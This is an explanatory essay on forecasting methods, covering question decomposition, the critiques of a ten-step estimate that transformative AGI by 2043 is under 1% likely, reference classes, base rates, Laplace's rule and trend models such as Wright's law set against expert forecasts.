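Splitting an event into alternatives, instead of requirements, raises its judged probability, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. According to support theory, proposed by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, people judge a description by the evidence it brings to mind, so a more detailed description of the same event seems more likely. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites an earlier study in which some undergraduates forecast terrorism as a whole, while others forecast attacks by Al Qaeda and attacks by anyone else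 separately. The separate forecasts added up to 2.4 times the single one. The paper also cites Tetlock and Lebow (2001), who found that unpacking made geopolitical assessments less coherent.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same problem in arguments that list many routes to an outcome. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. A forecaster who thinks 1% sounds too extreme and writes 10% for each route will get about 65%. Adding the missing routes to a chain can therefore easily make the estimate too high.

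### Ten steps to transformative AI

The best-known chain about AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a 2023 essay contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do nearly all human work, at human cost or less, by 2043. The paper lists ten conditions and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are met. The last column below shows the product of the probabilities up to that step.

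| Step | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
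| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and predicted that readers would struggle to get above 10%. They admitted that this difficulty came from the design, since multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. The steps must average about 79% to reach 10% and about 93% to reach 50%.

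On the Effective Altruism Forum, many critics of the essay objected that the steps depend on one another. For example, cheaper AI and larger chip production would probably arrive together. The authors agreed, but said their numbers already allowed for this. They would have put the probability of larger chip production far below 46% if they had not assumed that the earlier steps happened.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a more basic problem than the conditioning. In his view, the steps are mostly quantities that can make up for one another, so a shortfall in one need not prevent the outcome. Better algorithms, for example, can make up for less computing power. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the total of five random quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. If each is equally likely to fall above or below its average, the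 correct answer is one half, but requiring all five gives 1 in 32.

Sanders replied that the essay multiplied conditional probabilities, which the comparison left out. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help, because a war would make AGI harder to build by 2043 without making it impossible. Sanders said the 70% was already the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, and added that most wars would not. Christiano then asked why the essay listed only events that slow progress. In his reply, Sanders answered the point about war but not this question.

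Another commenter estimated the effect of the omission. The first five steps give about a 1% chance of being on track. The commenter supposed that three events, the opposites of the derailments, each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on track. At least one would then happen 14% of the time, raising the final answer from 0.4% to about 14%. With a 1% chance each, the answer would still be over 3%. One author replied that they had not given any probability to such events, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and would produce much higher numbers. That is a large concession, since the headline estimate depends on leaving these events out.

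The same commenter found a mistake in the conditioning. The 70% for war relied heavily on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make the most advanced chips. But by that step the chain already assumes that chip production has expanded massively, which would probably mean factories in many more places. The authors, who had conditioned their estimates carefully and publicly, accepted that they might have relied too much on where chips are made today.

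The definition of the outcome matters as much as the probabilities. Another commenter argued that AI could threaten humanity's survival without being cheap or having robots. Dropping those two steps raises the estimate to about 4%, and dropping the steps for chips and power as well raises it to 9%. The authors' own estimates also rise steeply with the date, from a quick guess of 3% for 2053 to 41% for 2100.

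By late 2026 the first step looks much more likely than 60%. Sanders wrote in 2023 that the algorithms for AGI clearly did not exist yet. The length of the software tasks that the best models could finish grew roughly 60-fold between the release of o1 at the end of 2024 and November 2026.

Progress on software bears less directly on the second step. The authors expected AI to learn slowly at tasks it must practise in the real world, such as driving or teaching children to swim, but thousands of copies can practise writing software at once. Nobody can yet observe the third step as the essay defines it, because it concerns the cost of an AI that can do nearly any job.

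Faster progress in algorithms should raise more than the first probability in the chain, because it is also evidence about learning and cost. Raising only the first step, to 95%, moves the answer from 0.4% to just 0.6%. If the first three steps were 95%, 80% and 50%, the answer would be 4% with the later steps unchanged.

The method needs tests on many questions, because the outcome for transformative AGI in 2043 cannot by itself show whether multiplying the probabilities of steps generally beats forecasting directly. If transformative AGI has not arrived by then, a forecast of 0.4% will have a Brier score of almost zero, and one of 14% will score 0.02. If it has arrived, they will score 0.99 and 0.74.

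### A structured method for intelligence analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested a different way of breaking up a judgement, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which intelligence agencies teach their staff. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side. She scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in favour.

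Fifty British analysts took part, and a random half had just received training in the method. They read about a man from an invented region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. The researchers calculated the correct probabilities that he belonged to each tribe, about 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, by assuming that the traits were independent within each tribe.

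Analysts using the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for those who worked as they liked and 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups of analysts could be due to chance (p = 0.14), but there is no evidence here that the method helped.

Both groups showed an unpacking effect. A man can belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to 177% with the method and 154% without it. When the same analysts judged only whether the man was friendly or hostile, their two answers added up to nearly 100%.

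Analysts who used the method were much better at judging which traits were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the other analysts. But this made no difference to their final probabilities, perhaps because adding up the scores against each explanation is a crude way to combine evidence.

Mandel and colleagues then adjusted each analyst's four answers by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. Answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, would each drop by five points. This cut the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 9, a total reduction of 61%.

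Correcting and averaging the answers of 50 analysts only made them about as accurate as a person who ignored all 12 traits. Someone who answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, and someone who repeated the four population shares would have been off by 9.5. Much of the gain came from removing answers that were far too high. The averages did rank the tribes better than individual analysts had, though, and averaging random numbers did not produce that improvement.

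The comparison used only one invented case, and its analysts scored evidence instead of multiplying the probabilities of steps. People who judge several related probabilities separately often contradict themselves, and this is the finding that applies to chains of steps. Checking that the estimates are consistent with each other takes little effort and can remove a good deal of error.

### Asking language models to decompose

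A language model can answer the same question twice without remembering its first answer, so researchers can compare two methods question by question. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, asked four models 100 yes-or-no questions using 38 prompts. The plain prompt asked only for a probability. The questions came from a public forecasting benchmark, had answers in December 2024 and covered subjects such as elections, markets and the weather.

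A prompt to break the event into parts worsened the Brier score by 0.007, and a prompt to make a Fermi estimate worsened it by 0.008. Splitting the question by time period improved it by 0.008. None of these differences was statistically significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, in which the forecaster updates a starting probability with each piece of evidence, clearly worsened the score, by 0.030. Prompts to start from how often similar events happen seemed to help slightly, but not on the researchers' main test.

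In a second study, which added two models that reason at length before answering, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a more elaborate prompt written by someone with an outstanding forecasting record. The prompt instructed the model to state its odds, think of two or three related events, revise the odds as if each had happened, and then give a final figure. This is close to the conditioning needed for a good chain of probabilities, but the prompt made scores worse by 0.023.

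These are weak tests of decomposition. The models had only the question to work from, whereas people who break up a question usually look up the parts. The models' Brier scores averaged between about 0.21 and 0.23, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The decomposition prompts led them to give answers further from 50%, which tend to be less accurate when the forecaster knows little.

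In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions that bore on each of 500 forecasting questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the smaller ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then read this material alongside the original research and gave a final probability. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the smaller questions to 0.132 with them, and it did better with them in 94.4% of random resamplings of the results. That is suggestive, though a little short of the usual standard for a two-sided test.

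The gain came entirely from better calibration, and the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The smaller questions also brought extra research, some of it two days newer, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from breaking up the question rather than from having more information. Bosse and colleagues also didn't multiply the probabilities. Gemini read the smaller forecasts and then made an overall judgement, which is how many human forecasters use a chain of steps.

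### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared forecasts of real events that people made by multiplying conditional probabilities with direct forecasts of the same events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes such a test. Four forecasters would share 70 forecasts and spend 20 minutes on each, with random assignment deciding whether they multiply conditional probabilities or forecast directly. They could finish in under six hours.

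Detecting a realistic effect on human forecasts would probably take a large study. In the language-model study, the difference in score between the Fermi prompt and the plain prompt had a standard deviation of 0.153 across forecasts. If the difference varies as much for humans, an improvement of 0.01 would be two standard errors above zero only after more than 900 questions, each answered both with and without a Fermi estimate.

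## How much do reference classes and base rates help?

Budzier's *Challenges, Causes, Cures*, a set of slides on project estimates, describes reference class forecasting in three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution. The forecaster does not need to split the question itself into parts or steps.

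In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman says he came across the idea in the 1970s, while leading a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, which was also close to two years.

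Kahneman and Amos Tversky later called a forecast based on the details of the case the inside view, and one based on the results of similar cases the outside view. The textbook took another eight years, so the outside view was accurate, but Kahneman calls that a fluke and does not count it as evidence.

A forecast based on a reference class like Fox's has to count the teams that gave up. If the 60% who finished were spread evenly between seven and ten years, it took nine and a half years for half of all the teams to finish, compared with eight and a half for half of the finishers. Technology forecasters can also leave out the failures, because people remember the inventions that arrived better than the ones that did not.

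Kahneman uses the base rate as a starting point and then adjusts it for what is special about the case. Probability theory gives a rule for the adjustment:

new odds = base-rate odds × (how common the evidence is among successes ÷ how common it is among failures)

In the earlier example of the kitchen builder, seven of ten neighbours had waited longer than promised, so the odds of finishing on time were 3 to 7. Suppose the family learns that its builder has no other jobs booked, and that this is twice as common among builders who finish on time as among those who overrun. The odds become 6 to 7, a probability of about 46%. In practice, forecasters usually have to guess ratios such as the "twice" here, so this step still depends on intuition.

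### The Good Judgment Project

The best experimental evidence on training people to use base rates comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could revise them until the question closed, after 102 days on average.

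In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each training module took about 45 minutes. In the probability module, people learned to consider reference classes, to average estimates from models, polls and experts, to extrapolate quantities that change smoothly, and to watch for overconfidence and other biases. In the scenario module, they learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees and avoid predicting too much change.

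Both kinds of training helped, and probability training helped slightly more. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions are double those defined earlier. On their scale, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Among people working alone, first-week forecasts scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training.

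The team repeated the experiment in each of the next three years, and the training never took more than an hour. Trained forecasters who worked alone scored better than untrained ones by 10% or 11% in the first year, 12% in the second, 6% in the third and 7% in the fourth. These are large gains for so little training, and they held up on hundreds of real questions.

The gain can't be credited to base rates alone, because the researchers tested each module as a package. The strongest reason for doubt is that the scenario module, which did not rely on reference classes, improved accuracy almost as much. Among people who worked alone and had answered more than 30 questions, the two modules did equally well in the first year.

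In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles they had used. Citing comparison classes, another name for reference classes, was the only principle clearly linked to more accurate forecasts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, wonders whether questions with a good reference class are simply easier. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the researchers scored each forecast relative to other people's forecasts on the same question. But the forecasters chose when to use a reference class, and the better ones may have done so more often.

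### What the best forecasters do

After the first year, the project grouped its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into their own teams. In the second year, these teams' first-week forecasts scored 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone, and their last-week forecasts scored 0.07, against 0.26.

Kokotajlo summarises Tetlock's description of how superforecasters work. They sometimes break a question into smaller ones, as in a Fermi estimate. They look for a base rate for each part or for the whole, and adjust it cautiously for the details. They then seek out other people's views, repeat the process until little changes, and combine the results. *Better forecasting*, a set of teaching notes by Collins, adds that superforecasters pay more attention to the time span than ordinary forecasters, who gave nearly the same probability to an event happening within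 six months as within twelve.

Superforecasters use base rates and split questions into parts, but we don't know whether these habits make them accurate. Nobody randomly assigned them to work without either habit. They also scored well on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and updated their forecasts often, which could explain their accuracy too. Kokotajlo finds it hard to tell how much of Tetlock's advice comes from data and how much from his interviews. The evidence is a little better for base rates than for splitting questions, because the training experiments included base rates.

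### Large construction projects

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a standard procedure for public works. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the procedure in 2005. According to Park's *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Britain made it compulsory for major projects in 2003, but American planners have been slow to adopt it.

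In reference class forecasting, a planner collects past projects of the same type, works out how far each exceeded its budget, and adds an allowance to the new estimate. The allowance depends on how much risk the client accepts. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues report in *Reference class forecasting*, using Flyvbjerg's data, that adding 40% to a railway estimate gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 68% cuts the risk of an overrun to 10%. A railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion.

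A fair test applies the allowance to projects outside the reference class, since an average correction will always suit the projects it came from. Several studies in Cantarelli and colleagues' review of 61 articles come close to such a test. One built a class from 30 long Chinese bridges and applied it to the Hangzhou Bay Bridge. The corrected estimates were closer to the final cost than the original estimate was. Another study used 23 completed construction projects and found that the method beat two standard techniques, one of which simulates many possible outcomes. An earlier study by the same researchers found that the method had this advantage only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

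Other results are less favourable. A study of 110 Icelandic transport projects found little to correct, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. A long case study of a Danish megaproject found no improvement, and its author blamed the politics surrounding the estimates. Results were mixed for the cost of dismantling nuclear power stations. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the correction would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the overall economic result.

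Sing, Kazeem and colleagues (2026), in *Synergies Strategies for Cost Contingency*, compared reference-class forecasting with a conventional risk analysis on 33 completed projects in Hong Kong. The reference-class estimates were too high by about 1% or 8% on average, depending on the size of the allowance, while the risk analysis estimates were about 17% too high. But the reference-class estimates were more accurate on only 18 of the 33 projects, so the method reduced the average bias without predicting individual projects much better. The risk analysis was also biased toward pessimism, whereas planners usually adopt reference classes to correct optimism.

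These tests are mostly about money, but the same procedure works for time. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2017) describes a study, commissioned by the Hong Kong government in 2012, that compared the costs and durations of 25 road projects with those of 863 similar ones. However, all the past roads in such a class were eventually built. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so researchers who wanted to estimate the cost of one proposed a class of other projects of similar novelty and complexity, which is a much looser comparison.

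Choosing a reference class is difficult even for ordinary projects. A study of 52 projects in Cantarelli and colleagues' review found that matching projects on more characteristics made forecasts more accurate but left fewer projects in each class, which made the results less reliable.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months, but technology forecasts may run for decades. The closest test at that range is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. Tetlock asked 13 well-educated forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts could be scored in 2022.

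The researchers compared the answers with a base rate, which gave every case a probability equal to how often such events actually happened. No one could have known those frequencies in advance, so the base rate had an unfair advantage. The table gives the Brier scores on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Question | Years ahead | How often it happened | Base rate for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
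|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Border changes | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Border changes | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Border changes | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Direct guesses beat the base rate at every range except the shortest range for nuclear weapons, even though the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. Specialists were clearly better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders.

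Intuition beat an explicit model here, but the model was very crude. It gave Sweden and Pakistan the same probability of declaring a bomb, when anyone who followed the news in 1997 knew that Pakistan was more likely to do so. A narrower class, such as countries with an active weapons programme, would have been harder to beat. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might be enough to reproduce the specialists' forecasts: whether a country has a weapons programme, whether it feels threatened, and whether reassurance or pressure could stop it. Such a checklist would itself be an explicit model, but the researchers did not score one.

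There were also few events to predict. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-changing subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting. The results show that some people can judge some things 25 years ahead, but not that they could predict when something will be invented.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts for different periods were consistent. If an event has a constant chance f in each period, its chance over T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a country with a 10% chance in each five-year period has a 41% chance over 25 years. Forecasters who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower figures than the formula for later periods, and the nuclear specialists came closest to it. Raising the long-range forecasts to match the formula would probably have increased the bias on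 nuclear weapons, where the average 25-year forecast was already six percentage points too high, but it would have helped on borders, where the average was three points too low.

### When there has never been a success

The compounding formula needs a known rate. If something has never happened, its base rate is zero, which few people would accept as a forecast. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace offers a way out. Assume that each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence comes in. The chance of n failures in a row is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more failures follow the first n, so

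chance of success within m years = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked how likely nuclear weapons were to be used in combat. They had not been used for 52 years, so Laplace's rule gives 16% for the next 10 years and 32% for the next 25. The non-specialists said 13% and 18% on average, and the nuclear specialists said 5% and 11%. No one had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the lower forecasts scored better. But a single outcome can't settle which forecast was right, and the specialists would have scored worst if a nuclear war had broken out in the first decade.

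To apply the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), we need a date when attempts began. Researchers usually trace the field to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which was 70 years ago. With n = 70, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If serious attempts became possible only about ten years ago, when researchers had enough computing power, then n = 10 and the chance is 10/21, or 48%. The rule gives a 50% chance of success within n + 1 years, which is 71 years with the first date and 11 with the second.

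This is a case of the reference-class problem. A forecaster who picks a start date is deciding which past years resemble the coming ones, and mathematics can't settle that choice. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some people consider certain events unique, while others say that every event is unique in some way and that uniqueness depends on how one defines the class. Their training module taught people to consider several classes before turning to the details. When people don't, the result is what Yudkowsky, quoted by Kokotajlo, calls "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class and neither can show that the other's is wrong.

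### Semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule has another fault. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the very first year and 91% within ten. Nobody should have given AGI those odds in 1956. In 2021 the researcher Tom Davidson applied a modified version to AGI, under the name semi-informative priors. The forecaster replaces the 50% with a first-year probability f that seems sensible for an ambitious research goal, and the formula becomes

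chance of success within m years = m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

Setting f to one half gives Laplace's rule. The next table shows the chance of AGI within ten years for three illustrative values of f and both start dates.

| First-year probability | Counting from 70 years ago | Counting from 10 years ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |

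Under the modified rule, the start date matters much less, but the answer depends heavily on f. To choose f, the forecaster has to estimate how often and how quickly comparable research goals have succeeded, which again requires choosing a reference class. The rule is still an improvement, because forecasters can look for evidence of how long past research programmes took, whereas a field's start date is mostly a matter of definition.

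If research effort produces success, the forecaster can also count each fixed amount of effort, rather than each year, as one attempt. Suppose the total effort ever spent on AI doubles every five years. The next ten years would then add three times as much effort as all the years before, and Laplace's rule would put the chance of success in that decade at about 75%, compared with 12% when counting years from 1956. Assuming a low probability for each early attempt would reduce the 75% figure, as it does when counting years.

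These priors are meant to leave out evidence of how close the technology is, which in 2026 is most of what people know. With a first-year probability of 1 in 300 and a start in 1956, the estimated chance of AGI within a decade fell slightly between 2021 and 2026, from 2.67% to 2.64%, because the only new input was five more years without success. The 60-fold growth in AI time horizons since the end of 2024 did not affect the estimate.

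A forecaster can treat the prior as a base rate and adjust it as the family did with the builder. Suppose she thinks recent progress would be ten times as likely if AGI were less than a decade away as if it were further off. A prior of 12% then rises to 58%, and a prior of 2.6% rises to 21%. The factor of ten is a judgement, and she would need some way to tell how much a given amount of progress shortens the distance that remains. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that it is fairly easy to predict further falls in the price of computing hardware or solar panels, but very difficult to predict the appearance of a new technology.

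## Have trend models forecast technology better than experts?

The costs of solar panels and computer chips have fallen so steadily that a forecaster can extend the trend with one line of arithmetic. The general form of Moore's law is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law is that the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production, the total amount ever made, doubles.

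Moore's law: cost after t years = present cost × (1 − r)ᵗ

Wright's law: future cost = present cost × (future cumulative production ÷ present cumulative production)⁻ᵇ

Here r is the yearly fall in cost, and b determines how much the cost falls as production grows. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so if b is 0.322, the cost falls 20% with each doubling. Researchers call that percentage the learning rate, and a graph of cost against cumulative production an experience curve.

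Suppose a battery costs $100 and the cost falls by 10% a year. Moore's law puts it at about $35 in ten years. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, Wright's law also gives $35 after 4.7 doublings, so the two forecasts agree if cumulative production doubles every 2.1 years. If it doubles every five years instead, Wright's law gives $64 in ten years, while Moore's law still gives $35.

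When cumulative production grows at a steady rate, Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, is equivalent to Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that improving technologies often spend decades in this phase, which makes it hard to tell from past data which law is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. In the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster gains little by averaging them.

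### How far a trend can be trusted

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a fixed amount plus a random shock. Let K be the typical size of the shock. A forecaster who looks τ years ahead misses τ future shocks, whose variance adds up to τK². She has also estimated the drift from only m past changes, which leaves an error with variance K²/m in the yearly rate, and projecting that rate over τ years multiplies the variance by τ². Adding the two gives

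variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If K is 10% and a forecaster has ten years of data, her forecast will typically be off by a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after twenty. With forty years of data, the twenty-year error drops to a factor of about 1.7. Farmer and Lafond also let part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger.

Farmer and Lafond tested their trend model on 53 technologies by hindcasting. For each past year, they made forecasts from the earlier data alone and compared them with what happened next. Errors from very different technologies followed the same distribution. People rarely judge their own uncertainty as well as this method did in the tests reported by Way and colleagues, which cover about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. The actual errors were close to the predicted ones for forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

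These results apply to technologies whose costs are already falling. Way and colleagues report that most technologies do not get cheaper after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecaster has to decide whether a technology is one that gets cheaper before choosing a formula.

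### The head-to-head test

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the closest comparison of trend models with experts. It covers six energy technologies, the only ones found to have both past expert cost forecasts and available 2019 costs. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible values as well as a best guess. Meng and colleagues used Moore's law and Wright's law to forecast 2019 costs from various past years, then checked both the models' and the specialists' forecasts against the actual costs.

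The trend models did better on both of the study's measures. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their median forecasts were closer to it. But every method, including the models, overestimated future costs for almost every technology.

A method can capture more outcomes by giving wider ranges. When Meng and colleagues compared 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, expert elicitations generally gave narrower ranges than the models did. But range width can't explain why the models' medians were closer to the actual outcomes.

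The modellers also already knew that solar power had become very cheap when they chose which methods to test. This hindsight is less worrying because both laws are decades old and leave a modeller little to adjust. Way and colleagues also cite a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and made with a simple version of Wright's law, that was far more accurate than the projections by the International Energy Agency and the large climate-policy models.

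The six technologies also amount to fewer than six independent tests. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* attributes the shared underestimate to changes across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces. If one cause pushed down most of the costs, whichever method gave the lower forecasts would have done better on most of the technologies. The result is good evidence about energy costs in the 2010s but weaker evidence about other technologies and periods.

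### When the trend itself changes

Wind power shows that trend models and experts can both miss a sudden acceleration. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) compares surveys of wind specialists from 2015 and 2020, the second of which had 140 participants. In 2015 the specialists gave a low estimate of future costs, with only a 10% chance that costs would fall further. In the five years to 2019, the cost of electricity from onshore wind fell by 28% to 36%, far more than the typical specialist's low estimate had implied.

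A model that extrapolated the long-run trend in onshore wind costs would have missed by about as much as the median specialist. Costs had fallen 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell 35% to 46% per doubling.

For offshore wind, specialists probably forecast costs better than a trend model would have. Some studies had found that costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so extending that trend would have meant forecasting further increases. The specialists correctly predicted a fall, although costs fell by 28% to 49%, much more than they expected.

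In the 2020 survey, the specialists expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. These percentages were similar to those in their 2015 forecast, but the starting cost was much lower, so the costs they predicted for 2050 were about half their earlier figures. For onshore wind, their forecast for 2035 implied a learning rate of about 13%, in line with the long-run record. They had largely continued the old trend from a lower starting cost. No one can check the 2050 forecasts yet, but the drop of about half in five years shows how uncertain they are.

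### Elaborate models did worse than simple ones

Economists who advise on climate policy use large computer models of the energy system, called integrated assessment models. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections from nine teams using these models. The average projection was that the cost of solar power systems would fall 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell 15% a year.

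After ten years, a cost that falls 15% a year is at about 20% of its starting level, while one that falls 2.6% a year is at 77%. The average projection was therefore nearly 4 times the actual cost. A forecaster who assumed a fall of 10% a year, roughly the rate for solar power over several decades, would have projected 1.8 times the actual cost.

Many of these elaborate models contain Wright's law, but the teams also set minimum costs for solar power and limits on how fast companies could build it. They needed some such limit, because a model that always picks the cheapest option would otherwise switch to solar power implausibly fast. However, they had little evidence for the particular values, and real costs repeatedly fell below the minimums. Each constraint made the projections more pessimistic about solar power. The modellers do not intend their projections as forecasts, so scoring them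 that way is a little harsh. The results still show that an explicit model can do much worse than a simple trend when its makers rely on cautious guesses for its limits.

Wright's law is also limited because the forecaster needs to know future production. Way and colleagues tested the formula on solar power, wind power and batteries using the amounts that companies later produced, and most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. This is a proper test of the link between production and cost, but a forecaster would have had to predict production as well, which the energy models also underestimated.

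Cost forecasts based on a learning rate depend heavily on how fast production is expected to grow. Solar energy output grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years. With a learning rate of 20% and cumulative production growing at the same pace, the cost would fall by 11% a year. Someone who expected growth of 20% a year would have forecast a fall of under 6% a year from the same learning rate. Moore's law doesn't require a production forecast, but it assumes that the cost will fall at the same rate however much companies build.

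Forecasters must also decide which experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. Even with the same learning rate, its projections differ substantially depending on whether experience with one design, region or part of a project carries over to others.

### Checking old predictions

Energy costs are a narrow sample, but several groups of researchers have collected old predictions of all kinds and checked which came true. The US Defense Department paid for two such projects by the Tauri Group, a consultancy. The earlier one checked the outcomes of 310 technology forecasts, according to New Space Economy. For the later one, which Carie Mullins wrote up in 2012, analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess and checked the outcomes of 1,055.

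Mullins also co-authored the best-known article from this work, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It most likely uses the smaller set, because Mullins later described the article as the outcome of the first project. Fye and colleagues tested nine features of each forecast, and only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods beat qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. More of the events that experts predicted eventually happened, but quantitative methods predicted the timing more accurately.

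Open Philanthropy then commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins could check 435 of the 761 assessable forecasts in 16 documents written between 1964 and 2000. Of these, 128 were about technology and the others covered population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

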